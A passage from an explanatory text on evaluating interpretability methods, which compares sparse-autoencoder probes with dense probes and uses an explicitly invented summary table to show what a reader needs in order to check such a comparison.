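One can test directly whether a second method adds information to a dense probe by combining their scores, for instance with a logistic regression fitted on validation data, and comparing the combination with the dense probe alone on test data. However, averaging often helps even when the second method adds nothing new. If two equally good scores have errors of size $\sigma$ with a correlation of $\rho$, their average has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 13% smaller at $\rho=0.5$. A fair control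 therefore combines the dense probe with a second baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison and found that no combination that included SAE probes consistently beat combinations of baselines alone.

### What a reader needs in order to check a comparison

The summary below describes an invented comparison. It claims that an SAE probe is no worse than a dense probe at detecting requests for help with fraud.

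| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and margin | No worse by more than 0.01 AUROC, fixed before anyone scored the test data |
| Methods | SAE probe on 16 latents, dense probe, word counts, prompted model |
| Data | 40 datasets from unrelated sources, each with 400 labelled prompts for all choices and 1,000 for testing |
| Tuning | 50 settings for each probe, including layer and pooling; 10 prompts for the prompted model |
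| Compute and time | One public SAE, about 200 chip-hours to train; two hours of a person's time to read its latents |
| Average AUROC | Dense 0.951, SAE 0.947, prompted model 0.930, word counts 0.902 |
| SAE minus dense | −0.004, 90% interval −0.007 to −0.001, from 10,000 resamples of the datasets |
| Wins | SAE ahead on 15 of 40, largest gain 0.02, largest loss 0.05 |
| Repeats | Three random draws of the training prompts gave −0.003, −0.004 and −0.005 |
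| Combination | Dense with SAE gained 0.001 over dense alone; dense with a second dense probe gained 0.001 |
| Release | Code, prompts and every method's score on every test example |

The whole interval lies above −0.01, so the claim holds. It also lies below zero, so the SAE probe is slightly worse, and the results for the combination give no sign that the SAE probe's errors are usefully different. Someone who wants to read the latents might accept the loss after looking at the dataset where it was 0.05. The result has been shown for only one SAE, because nobody trained another with a different seed. A summary of a steering comparison would also need to give the judge's name and prompt and, for each method, the gap between the judge's ratings and people's.

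The last row lets outsiders run their own paired tests. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) found that few published studies in its field reported the outputs that such tests require, and had to rebuild the rival models from the papers' descriptions.
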